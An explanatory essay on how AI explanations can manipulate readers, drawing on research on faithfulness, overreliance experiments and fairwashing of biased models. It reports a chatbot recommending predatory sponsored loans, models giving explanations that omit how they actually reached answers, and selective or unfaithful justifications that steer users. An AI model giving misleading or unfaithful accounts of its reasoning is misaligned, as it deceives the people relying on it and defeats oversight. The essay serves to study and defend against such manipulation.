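# How AI explanations can be used to manipulate the people who read them

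## What an AI explanation is and how it can manipulate

An explanation is any statement of reasons that a user sees alongside an AI system's answer, prediction or recommendation. For example, a bank's scoring model may list the factors that counted most against a rejected applicant, a film service may tell a viewer that it recommended a thriller because she liked another one, and a chatbot may add a paragraph justifying its answer. The end user is the person who reads the explanation and decides what to do. The operator is the company or person who deploys the system and controls its instructions and interface. Explanations are usually meant to let people check a system and contest its decisions. But most end users see only the answer and the explanation, so whoever shapes the explanation can also steer them.

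In an invented example, a woman wants to borrow $10,000 and asks the assistant on a loan-comparison site to choose between two offers. Loan A runs for three years at 8% interest and costs $313 a month, or about $11,280 in all. Loan B runs for five years at 10% and costs $212 a month, or about $12,750 in all. She says she cannot pay more than $250 a month. The assistant recommends Loan B, and the site earns a commission if she takes it. The recommendation is defensible given her limit, but the explanation that comes with it could still be dishonest.

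Researchers have observed something similar. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, under instructions that favoured sponsors. When the sponsor offered something likely to harm the user, such as a predatory loan, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 still recommended it 71% of the time.

### The kinds of explanation

The older techniques explain models that score or classify. A factor list ranks the inputs by their influence on one result. LIME, a common method, produces such a list by making many small changes to the input, recording how the output changes, and fitting a simple formula to the results. SHAP, the main alternative, divides the score among the inputs using a rule from game theory.

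A developer can also train a small decision tree or a short set of rules to imitate the complex model, and show users that imitation. Its fidelity is how often it gives the same output as the original, but the two can agree for different reasons. If income and neighbourhood are closely correlated, rules that mention only income can match the outputs of a model that relies on neighbourhood. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) warns that a high-fidelity explanation may fail to reflect the model's biases.

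A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the result, for example that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had another $2,000 in savings. There are usually many such explanations to choose from. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) compares ten counterfactual algorithms on one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. One algorithm found no explanation. Of the other nine, one changed only the bank-account entry, another changed only the figure for other investments, and another changed all fourteen features, including sex and age. The explanations differ partly because a complex model generally has no single "true internal reason" for its output, so each technique brings its own assumptions. Several explanations can therefore be correct, but one that cites a factor the model ignored is still wrong.

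A language model's explanation is ordinary prose. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes local explainability, which accounts for a single output, from mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings. End users rarely see mechanistic work. They get a post-hoc explanation, which the model writes after the answer to justify or account for it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model generates this text by the same process as the answer, without access to any record of how it produced the answer.

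A model's explanation of its answer can differ from how it computed that answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one. The answer was right, but the description, though plausible, left out the lookup table.

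Many models also write a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that comes before the final answer. The model uses the trace as input when it generates the answer, so the trace can shape the answer, which a post-hoc explanation cannot do. But the trace doesn't always shape the answer. Barez and colleagues imagine asking a model for the perimeter of a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, in a prompt that includes the false hint that these add up to 32. The model may apply the Pythagorean theorem correctly, then copy 32 into the last line without ever mentioning the hint.

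Barez and colleagues call a reasoning trace faithful only if its steps matter to the answer, the answer depends on those steps, no critical cause is missing, and the reasoning is sound. The last requirement is odd, since a trace can accurately report bad reasoning, and they partly concede this.

Reasoning traces also aren't necessarily easy for people to interpret. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) trained four models on different styles of trace. Training on traces from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 gave the best accuracy on a question-answering benchmark, but people rated those traces the hardest to interpret.

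### Faithful, true, plausible

*Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025) distinguishes three properties of an explanation that are easy to confuse. An explanation is faithful if it reports what in the model actually produced the output, truthful if it agrees with external facts or the source material, and plausible if its audience finds it understandable and convincing.

Any of these can be present without the others. Suppose the loan assistant misreads Loan B's 10% rate as 6% and recommends the loan for that reason. The explanation "Loan B has the lower rate" is then faithful but false. The four explanations below all accompany the same recommendation.

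| Explanation | What the borrower reads | True? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | "Loan B costs $212 a month, within your limit of $250. Loan A costs $313. Over its full term, Loan B costs about $1,470 more." | Yes | Yes. Her limit decided the matter and the commission played no part. |
| Selective | "Loan B costs $101 less each month." | Yes, but the higher total is missing | As far as it goes |
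| False | "Loan B is the cheaper loan overall." | No | Possibly, if the assistant misread the terms |
| Unfaithful | The same words as the honest explanation | Yes | No. A hidden instruction to favour the lender decided the matter. |

The honest and unfaithful explanations are identical, so even a careful reader can't tell them apart. To do that, someone would have to remove the hidden instruction, or raise the borrower's limit to $400, and see whether the recommendation changed.

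A selective explanation can mislead even when every statement in it is accurate. Goethals and colleagues describe providers who pick, from many "technically correct" explanations, the one that suits their own interests, and they distinguish this from fabrication. A borrower who overlooks the total cost of a loan may be worse off whether the explanation was selective or fabricated.

*Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Maes, Michiels and Smets, 2025) uses films to draw a similar distinction between factual error and unfaithfulness. Telling a fan of *Casino Royale* to watch *The Bourne Identity* because "it is also in Paris" is a factual error. Telling a James Bond fan that the system picked *The Bourne Identity* for its spy hero is unfaithful if the system never looked at the plot and only matched the viewer with others who had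 liked the film. The paper calls an explanation misleading when it is both inaccurate and persuasive, so an absurd falsehood that nobody believes would not count.

How plausible an explanation seems therefore depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that technical vocabulary may persuade a layperson, while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. Similarly, a first-time borrower might not ask about the total cost of Loan B, which a loan officer would ask about immediately.

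Language models' explanations do carry information about how the models decide. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a test in which other models tried to predict a model's behaviour, with and without its explanations. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best-performing models they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. Most of the errors remained, however, and an explanation can be a good guide to typical cases while omitting the one factor, such as a commission, that the reader would most like to know about.

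### From explanation to decision

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, write the path from a question to a human decision as a chain:

x → AI model → (ŷ, e) → H → y_H

Here x is the input, ŷ the model's answer, e the explanation, H the human reader and y_H the reader's final decision. For the borrower, x is the pair of offers plus her monthly limit, ŷ is "take Loan B", and y_H is her signature or refusal. Because e can change while x and ŷ stay the same, someone can give a wrong answer a more convincing argument. Fan and colleagues call doing this deliberately an adversarial explanation attack. A test of the model's accuracy would not detect it, since ŷ is unchanged.

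The explanation can change the reader's trust in the system, so that she relies on the site for her mortgage next year as well. In a study by Lakkaraju and Bastani, domain experts' trust in a problematic model rose or fell depending on the explanation they saw. The explanation can also change what she believes about a particular claim, for instance that Loan B is cheap. Or it can change her choice while all her beliefs remain true, by focusing her attention on the monthly payment.

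People can find it hard to notice when an explanation influences their choices. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), researchers modelled how people combine an AI recommendation with its factor scores, then altered the scores to push decisions in a chosen direction. Participants made more unfair decisions and had difficulty detecting anything abnormal in the explanations. The experiment tested only explanations given as scores, so it does not show how readers respond to altered prose.

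### Persuasion, error and manipulation

Honest persuasion gives the borrower reasons that she can check against the two offers and still endorse. Manipulation influences her by misleading her or bypassing her judgement. A deceptive explanation is one that supports a false claim or hides the real reason for an output, and it can result from an honest error. If the site's data feed carries last month's rates, the assistant will give her a deceptive explanation, but this isn't manipulation, because the mistake serves no one and is as likely to favour Loan A as Loan B. An early proposal, *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), likewise tried to exclude errors by counting as manipulation only influence that a system's objective gives it an incentive to exert.

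Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation beyond these rough boundaries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last substantively revised in March 2026) sorts most accounts into three loose groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Pressure, which includes nagging and emotional blackmail, is the least relevant to explanations, although "this rate disappears tonight" would count as pressure.

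Bypassing accounts hold that manipulation gets around a person's deliberation. One influential version defines manipulation as hidden influence. This definition is appealing for language models because an influence can be hidden without anyone intending it, and it covers the unfaithful loan explanation well. The selective explanation is a poor fit for a bypassing account because it influences the borrower through her reasoning. She reads that Loan B costs $101 less a month, thinks about it and draws a reasonable conclusion from the information she has.

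Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds that people accept ordinary testimony without much deliberation and that nobody calls this manipulation. He also objects that if manipulation is wrong only because it is hidden, it stops being wrong once exposed, which shifts the burden of detection onto the victim. On that view, a "sponsored" label would excuse the loan site even if its explanations still omitted the total cost.

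Trickery accounts of manipulation start from deception and widen it. On the philosopher Robert Noggle's version, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. Paying too much attention to something of minor relevance counts as falling short, so the definition covers selective explanations. But it also requires that someone try to cause the failure. An operator who writes an instruction to talk up Loan B is plainly trying, but an explanation can also become selective without anyone intending it. Klenk describes website software that tests several designs on visitors and automatically installs the winner. Such software could also test twenty wordings of an explanation and keep the one that brings the most applications. That wording might happen to omit the total cost, even though no one tried to trick the reader.

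One response is to impute intention from the designer, the product's purpose, the user or the system's foreseeable effects, as *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposes a functional test, under which a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. A system would meet that test if its trace showed it weighing how much business the total cost would drive away. Most cases will lack such clear evidence. The question of intent matters in practice because EU law prohibits certain manipulative techniques.

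Klenk prefers a definition of manipulation that does not require intention. On his indifference view, an influence is manipulative if it aims at an effect and the choice of means is not explained by the aim of revealing reasons to the person. One can read this in terms of function and ask what a given wording is there to do. A wording that is there because it produces applications is manipulative, whether or not it is true. In *Beyond Technical Transparency*, Petrocchi, Tiribelli and colleagues apply the view to AI explanations and warn that an operator can give enough information to look transparent while guiding users towards whatever benefits the operator. They also hold that even a correct and helpful answer can manipulate if no explanation reveals the reasons behind the influence. Taken strictly, that would make many harmless answers suspect.

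Klenk acknowledges that if generating text is never aimed at revealing reasons, every language model counts as manipulative and the concept no longer separates legitimate uses from illegitimate ones. There is also no settled test for indifference. He suggests comparing the actual output with what the system would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. For the borrower, an informative explanation would surely include the extra $1,470, so leaving it out is evidence of indifference. In less clear cases, people will disagree about what an informative explanation contains.

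Still, the indifference view deals best with the cases that language models make common, where optimisation produces the wording and no one can identify a person who planned the manipulation. Its drawback is that whether an explanation counts as manipulative depends on how the wording came about, which the end user cannot see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Anne Barnhill's more practical position that agreeing on a definition often matters less than identifying the feature of an influence that prompts the complaint. That feature is easy enough to identify in the loan examples, where it is a missing cost, a false total or a concealed instruction.

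### Who or what does the manipulating

The operator has the most direct control, since it chooses the explanation technique and writes the instructions. Goethals and colleagues list three motives: avoiding liability, promoting the provider's own beliefs and making money. In the loan case, the site's operator might want to hide discrimination in its scoring as well as earn its commission.

An advertiser doesn't need access to an AI system to influence its explanations, because it can pay the operator. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) relayed warnings that explanations could become dark patterns, which are interface designs that trick people into actions they would otherwise avoid, and could align users' decisions with a third party's interests. Google brought adverts to its AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025, and OpenAI began piloting them in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to *Just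 Ask for a Table* (2026). Adverts near an answer give operators a motive to alter the reasons in it, but don't prove that anyone has done so.

Attackers work against the operator as well as the user. Fan and colleagues describe a financial assistant whose explanations pass through intermediary software before reaching the screen. Someone who compromises that software can rewrite the reasons for choosing Loan B without access to the model. Attackers can also poison the training data, though this is slower.

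Sometimes nobody intends the manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that language models can pick up manipulative behaviour by imitating their training texts, including novels. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model to win the approval of human raters, may also cause it. If an authoritative tone leads raters to approve wrong answers, training rewards that tone. A loan assistant could learn that a short, confident case for Loan B scores better than one that mentions the extra $1,470, without any commission or instruction. On a real site, both kinds of cause may be present. An operator's instruction might determine the recommendation, while training on human approval makes the justification smooth, and it would then be hard to work out afterwards which had misled the borrower.

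## Why explanations make people accept answers, right or wrong

People are more likely to accept an answer that comes with reasons, even when nobody has tampered with the answer or the reasons. This gives dishonest operators an advantage from the start, but it is also a risk for honest ones, because an explanation meant to help users catch mistakes may instead increase overreliance. Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong.

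### Empty reasons and the feeling of understanding

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, a 1978 paper by the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues, describes an experiment at a university photocopier. An experimenter approached people who were about to make copies and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard either a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), which is true of anyone at a photocopier. When the favour was small, 60% of people agreed to the request alone, 94% with the real reason and 93% with the empty one.

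Retellings often leave out what happened with larger favours. When the experimenter had more pages to copy than the other person, 24% agreed to the bare request, 24% agreed after the empty reason and 42% agreed after the real one. The empty reason worked only for small favours. Each group also had only about 15 to 25 people. Valerie Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or Mindfulness*, challenged the result for small favours too. In her experiments, people agreed less readily when the reason was something the asker could have controlled, so they were evidently listening to it. On this evidence, an empty reason might persuade someone to watch a film, but probably not to take out a five-year loan.

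In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019) tested how explanations that convey no information affect people's trust in software. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended meals. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones and a third saw empty ones. People who saw empty explanations reported levels of trust similar to those who saw real ones. With about ten people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a difference. It also measured only the trust people reported, which may not predict whether they would follow bad advice.

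A reader can also feel that she understands more than she does. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) named this the illusion of explanatory depth in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and the ratings fell after people tried to write out step by step how each one works. Michael Chromik and colleagues (2021) found a similar effect with factor lists produced by SHAP in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*. In one study with 40 participants and another with 107 crowd workers, people without technical training rated their understanding of a model lower after the researchers tested it. Someone who has read a tidy paragraph in favour of Loan B may also feel sure of her choice until a friend asks what the loan will cost in total.

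Smooth writing probably strengthens that feeling. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, review research in which people preferred longer and more detailed explanations, and suggest that readers who don't engage closely may rely on fluency or superficial signs of expertise. Training on human ratings then rewards models for writing that way. In an experiment by Mark Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, summarised in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The length of a person's explanation is a fair clue to how much they know, since someone who knows little about a subject soon runs out of things to say, but a language model can write three fluent paragraphs in support of a right answer or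 a wrong one.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh whether checking an AI's answer is worth the effort, rather than accepting it passively. A reader can solve the problem herself, accept the AI's answer, or use the explanation to check it. She will check only if that takes clearly less effort than solving the problem and if being right matters enough to her.

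In five experiments, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. In difficult mazes, which were slow to solve alone, an easy-to-follow explanation reduced overreliance compared with an answer alone. Explanations that took more effort to follow were less useful, and people relied less on wrong answers when more money was at stake. If people were only responding to the presence of reasons, a clear explanation should have made them accept more wrong answers in the difficult mazes too.

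### Reliance on right and wrong answers

Most AI explanations are harder to check than a path through a maze. Kim and colleagues tested ordinary chatbot explanations on 308 American adults. Each person answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional language model called Theta supplied a response to each question. Theta was right half the time, but nobody told the participants. Some responses gave only the answer, while others added a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, or both.

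The researchers made the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. Right and wrong answers therefore came with the same kind of confident paragraph. The last column of the table averages participants' accuracy over the two cases.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
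|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by almost 5, so people's overall accuracy rose slightly. Sources alone did better, because they lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points while still raising agreement with right ones. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

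Agreement with Theta's errors was high from the start because the researchers deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong. It had little room to rise, so the experiment may understate how much explanations increase overreliance on easier questions.

Participants rated how well each response justified its answer on a scale from 1 to 7. Explanations of right answers scored 5.52 on average and explanations of wrong answers 5.51. Explanations also made people less curious. When Theta was wrong, 65% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question if it gave only its answer, compared with 28% if it also gave an explanation.

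People also didn't spend much longer on the task. The average time per question went up by about two seconds when Theta was right and ten seconds when it was wrong, even though the explanation could be as long as 180 words. Some people may have used the explanation as a substitute for thinking about the question, and others may have skimmed it.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which gave readers an easy way to catch the error. In the Brazil example, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live there, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Readers agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Some readers noticed, but most accepted an answer that the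 explanation beneath it disproved. Only three questions produced contradictions, so part of the gap could come from differences between the questions.

Opening a link takes more effort than reading, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link chose the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any. More careful people may have been more likely to open links, so the links may not account for the whole difference.

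In an earlier round of interviews by the same researchers, checking sources helped one participant correct a wrong answer. ChatGPT had to work out how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square, but it got the size of the board wrong. The participant accepted the result at first, then checked the sources, spotted the mistake and corrected the answer.

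An explanation doesn't need persuasive wording to make people accept an answer. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues asked 320 people to predict either whether a student had passed a course or whether someone in old American census data earned more than a set amount. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Depending on the group, the prediction came alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The explanations appeared word by word to encourage people to read them.

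Neutral explanations gave the clearest increase in reliance over the prediction alone, although the researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to produce more reliance. The effect tapered off with the most extreme explanations, which were exaggerated and perhaps less believable. Average accuracy did not change meaningfully in any group, even though participants made twenty decisions each and learned after every one whether they had been right, which is more feedback than most users of AI get.

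An exploratory analysis suggests why it didn't help people to follow a fairly accurate model more often. People who saw only the prediction tended to follow it more when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some sense of when to doubt it. Explanations weakened that sense, increasing reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. The researchers looked for this pattern after seeing the main results, so it needs a separate test. Each explanation also supported the model's actual prediction, and readers may react differently to deliberately false ones.

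Experience with the task doesn't necessarily protect people either. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations. Some worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. The rationales did not improve decisions compared with recommendations alone, and may have led evaluators to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential. The working-paper version by Lane and Boussioux covers 3,002 screening decisions and links reliance on explanations to the heavy mental load of the task.

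Accounts of the experiment differ on how much the rationales increased agreement with the AI. Léonard Boussioux, one of the lead researchers, says in the Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver's Seat* that explanations made people significantly more likely to follow the recommendations. However, *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* (2026), an account by the consultancy Okoone, reports about 75% agreement both with and without a rationale. Evaluators who never saw the AI's recommendations made the same choices as the AI 54% of the time.

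If those figures are right, the recommendation accounted for most of the effect on evaluators' decisions, and the rationale mainly changed which mistakes they made. According to Okoone, evaluators who read a rationale for rejection turned down more proposals that a panel of four experts considered worth advancing. A written case against a proposal gives a busy evaluator a justification to record, and nobody finds out later that the rejected project would have succeeded.

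### Logic problems and visual puzzles

Explanations can also make people much more accurate. In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 science and engineering students ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI answered six correctly. Students who saw only the AI's answers scored 48.5%, below the 60% they would have got by copying it every time. Those who also saw explanations written by a language model scored 72.5%.

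Students did better with the model's explanations both when it was right and when it was wrong. They accepted 89.2% of its right answers, compared with 62.5% among students who saw the answers alone. When the model was wrong, they found the correct answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% without explanations, so they still got more than half of these questions wrong. This is a step towards appropriate reliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

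However, the explanations in this experiment were unusual because they covered every answer choice, while most chatbots give reasons only for the answer they chose. The researchers had asked ChatGPT for a sentence or two on how each choice related to the argument, so a student who doubted the AI's answer could also read about the alternatives. Other researchers have compared two-sided explanations with one-sided ones to see whether they could be a possible safeguard.

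The type of question alone can't account for the benefit, because a third group of students had explanations by human experts for the same ten questions and scored only 55.5%. Cohen and colleagues took the expert explanations from Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021). *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, the 2021 paper, also used LSAT questions and found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct, without improving their overall performance.

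Cohen and colleagues got quite different results with visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel of a three-by-three grid of shapes. In the first of two experiments, 27 students answered each puzzle, then saw the AI's answer and then an explanation, and could change their own answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was almost the same, 48.8%, after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the AI's answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale when they saw the explanation, even though their answers were no better.

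The second experiment divided 100 students among five kinds of support, again with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Students who saw a written explanation scored 57.0%, slightly above the 53.5% of those who saw only the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, students with written explanations found the correct answer only 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for students who saw the probabilities that the model assigned to each option.

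In the first version of the paper, the authors took this gap as evidence that fluent explanations hide errors. They called the combination of higher confidence and no better performance the "Persuasion Paradox". In the revised version, the differences in recovery are not statistically significant (p = .055, just above the usual .05 threshold), and the authors have dropped that framing. They now conclude that no single form of support was best across the tasks.

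The retreat seems right, because the groups differed in more than the explanation. The researchers gave each group its own set of puzzles, chosen so that the AI would be right on six out of ten. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the written explanations and the answers they supported, while DCNet, a specialised image model, produced the probabilities. Some of the gap in recovery may be due to which puzzles each model got wrong.

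The LSAT result is more solid, although each group had 20 students. The paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy and recovery, so one may be a misprint, but a difference of 24 percentage points in accuracy is still hard to dismiss.

### Laypeople and doctors

The same explanation can affect two readers differently. Xu, Hu and colleagues studied this with photographs of skin in *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis* (*Nature Medicine*, August 2026). The paper followed a 2025 preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*.

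In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of twelve photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or an ordinary mole. For each photograph, they saw an AI system's prediction and its confidence. The researchers chose the photographs so that each participant got ten correct predictions and two wrong ones. One group saw nothing more, another also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, another saw similar images, and the last read an explanation by a language model.

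| What came with the prediction | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Written explanations helped people most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. Because the AI was right on most photographs, they gave the largest overall gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone, though the difference in final performance between formats was not statistically significant. On these figures, adding a written explanation would do more harm than good if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time, assuming that people reacted to a weaker system in the same way.

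Laypeople were poor judges of the explanations. Three dermatologists rated each explanation for correctness and informativeness. When the AI's prediction was right, participants followed written explanations more than heat maps or similar images, and the difference was more noticeable among explanations the dermatologists had rated as poor. Laypeople also found vague or generic explanations more convincing, according to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, and vague statements are harder to prove wrong.

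In one example from the preprint, the AI classified a harmless but irregular mole as melanoma and explained that one half didn't match the other. Asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma, and anyone could see in the photograph that the mole was lopsided. But a layperson couldn't judge whether this kind of asymmetry, in this mole, meant cancer. The researchers report that the explanations rarely invented features but often relied on signs that were only partly present or hard to see.

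In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of typing in their own diagnoses for twelve images covering many possible skin conditions. The AI's predictions improved their accuracy considerably, and when the AI was wrong their accuracy hardly changed, whatever kind of explanation they had. Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors' knowledge protected them.

Part of that resilience may come from how the experiment measured it. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time, so a wrong prediction could lower their accuracy very little. A doctor who copied the AI's mistake scored zero, the same as a doctor who would have made a different mistake. The laypeople got about 70% right unaided, so their accuracy could drop much more.

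To compare people on the same task, the researchers gave 320 medical students the same images as the physicians. The students deferred to the AI more often, which supports the claim about expertise, but the measure has a similar weakness. It counted people as deferential if they never gave a correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong, even if they rejected the AI's answer and named a different wrong disease.

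DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that physicians gained less from the written explanations than from the prediction alone (17.7 points against 25.8), though the difference was not statistically significant. The explanations did make physicians' confidence correspond more closely to whether they were right than it had without AI. For laypeople, written explanations of wrong predictions made that correspondence worse.

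In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), Xu writes that an expert can compare an explanation with what she already knows, while a less experienced reader may treat the explanation as part of the evidence. Expertise protects less if the expert hasn't yet formed a view. The share of physicians who counted as deferential was 19 points higher among those who saw the written explanation before making their own diagnosis than among those who diagnosed first.

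*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* gives some support to the idea that expertise makes explanations useful. In the experiment, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. That is a small gain for readers who should be among the best equipped to check the AI, and it was uneven, since 34 improved, 22 stayed the same and 20 got worse.

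### Does the chance to check explain the results?

*In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld (2023), offers a way to reconcile findings like these. It argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. An LSAT question suits this well because the whole argument is on the page, and a student can check each sentence of the explanation against it. In the student-performance task, a reader can confirm from the table that a pupil studies five to ten hours a week, but not whether that outweighs the pupil's absences. Innovation screeners can verify even less, because nobody yet knows which proposals will succeed.

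The skin images suggest that readers need to be able to check both the fact in an explanation and the step from that fact to the conclusion. The layperson looking at the lopsided mole could verify the fact, which probably made the wrong diagnosis more convincing. Laypeople are less able than the dermatologist to check whether the diagnosis follows from the fact, which is why a true but selective explanation can persuade them so effectively.

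Most of the support for this account comes from comparing experiments that differ in many ways at once. Explanations for LSAT questions and visual puzzles differ in how easy they are to check, but Cohen and colleagues also changed the model, the style of explanation and the quality of the probabilities between the two tasks. They acknowledge that they can't isolate any single cause. The maze experiments are better evidence because the researchers varied the effort of checking while keeping the type of task the same, although mazes are very different from medical or financial advice.

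Most people accepted the wrong answer even though they could have checked the Brazil explanation with one rough division, using numbers already in the paragraph. Being able to check is evidently not enough if readers see no reason to do it. These participants were paid the same whether they were right or wrong, so people with money at stake might have checked more carefully, as they did in the mazes.

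The account can also become circular. Everything needed to solve a visual puzzle is on the screen, so in one sense the puzzles are as easy to check as the LSAT questions. Cohen and colleagues suggest that translating a verbal explanation back into shapes and positions takes extra mental work. That is plausible, but if the only evidence that checking was hard is that the explanation didn't help, no result could count against the theory. Researchers would need to measure the effort separately, for example by asking people to verify an explanation and timing them.

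With that caveat, ease of checking is the best available guide to when an explanation will help, but it is also useful to anyone who wants to mislead. The borrower can see at a glance that Loan B's monthly payment is within her limit, but she has to multiply to find its total cost. An operator who knows which checks people make can fill the explanation with statements that pass them and leave her to work out the total cost.

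## How a system's owner can present a biased model as fair

A lender whose model penalises women has a reason to show refused applicants and regulators an explanation that mentions only income and debt. Such an explanation can match the model's decisions almost perfectly, and sometimes every statement in it is true.

### A perfect match that misleads

Lakkaraju and Bastani worked out when this is possible. They consider a complex model B and a simple explanation E, such as a short list of rules, that imitates it. The error L(E, B) is the share of cases in which the two give different outputs, and fidelity is what remains:

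fidelity = 1 − L(E, B)

Their proof that even perfect fidelity isn't enough needs only two inputs. Readers expect the model to use x₁ and think it should never use x₂. The two are perfectly correlated, and in fact x₁ = x₂ for every person in the data. The model and the explanation are:

B = 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

E = 1 if x₁ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

The model uses only the forbidden factor, and the explanation mentions only the acceptable one. Since x₁ always equals x₂, the two always give the same output, so L(E, B) = 0 and fidelity is 100%. A reader who would reject the model for using x₂ cannot learn from E that it does. A fidelity test on real people cannot expose the difference, because it never includes a case in which the factors differ. Someone would have to give the model an invented case, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, for which the explanation predicts 1 and the model outputs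 0.

Real factors are rarely so neatly matched, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also give a general condition. They assume that a reader trusts a model if its explanation includes the factors she expects, leaves out the ones she forbids, and disagrees with the model in no more than a share ε₊ of cases. If she would distrust the model on seeing its workings, a misleading explanation is sure to exist when:

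L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊

Here L(E, B) is the error of the best explanation that may mention any factor. ε_R is how often the model disagrees with the best substitute that uses only acceptable factors. It is small when acceptable factors such as postcode allow the substitute to reconstruct the forbidden one. ε_A is the extra error from requiring the explanation of the substitute to use only acceptable factors too. The published definition of ε_A has its sign reversed, but the argument works once that is corrected. The proof includes ε_R twice, once for replacing the original model with the substitute and once for switching back.

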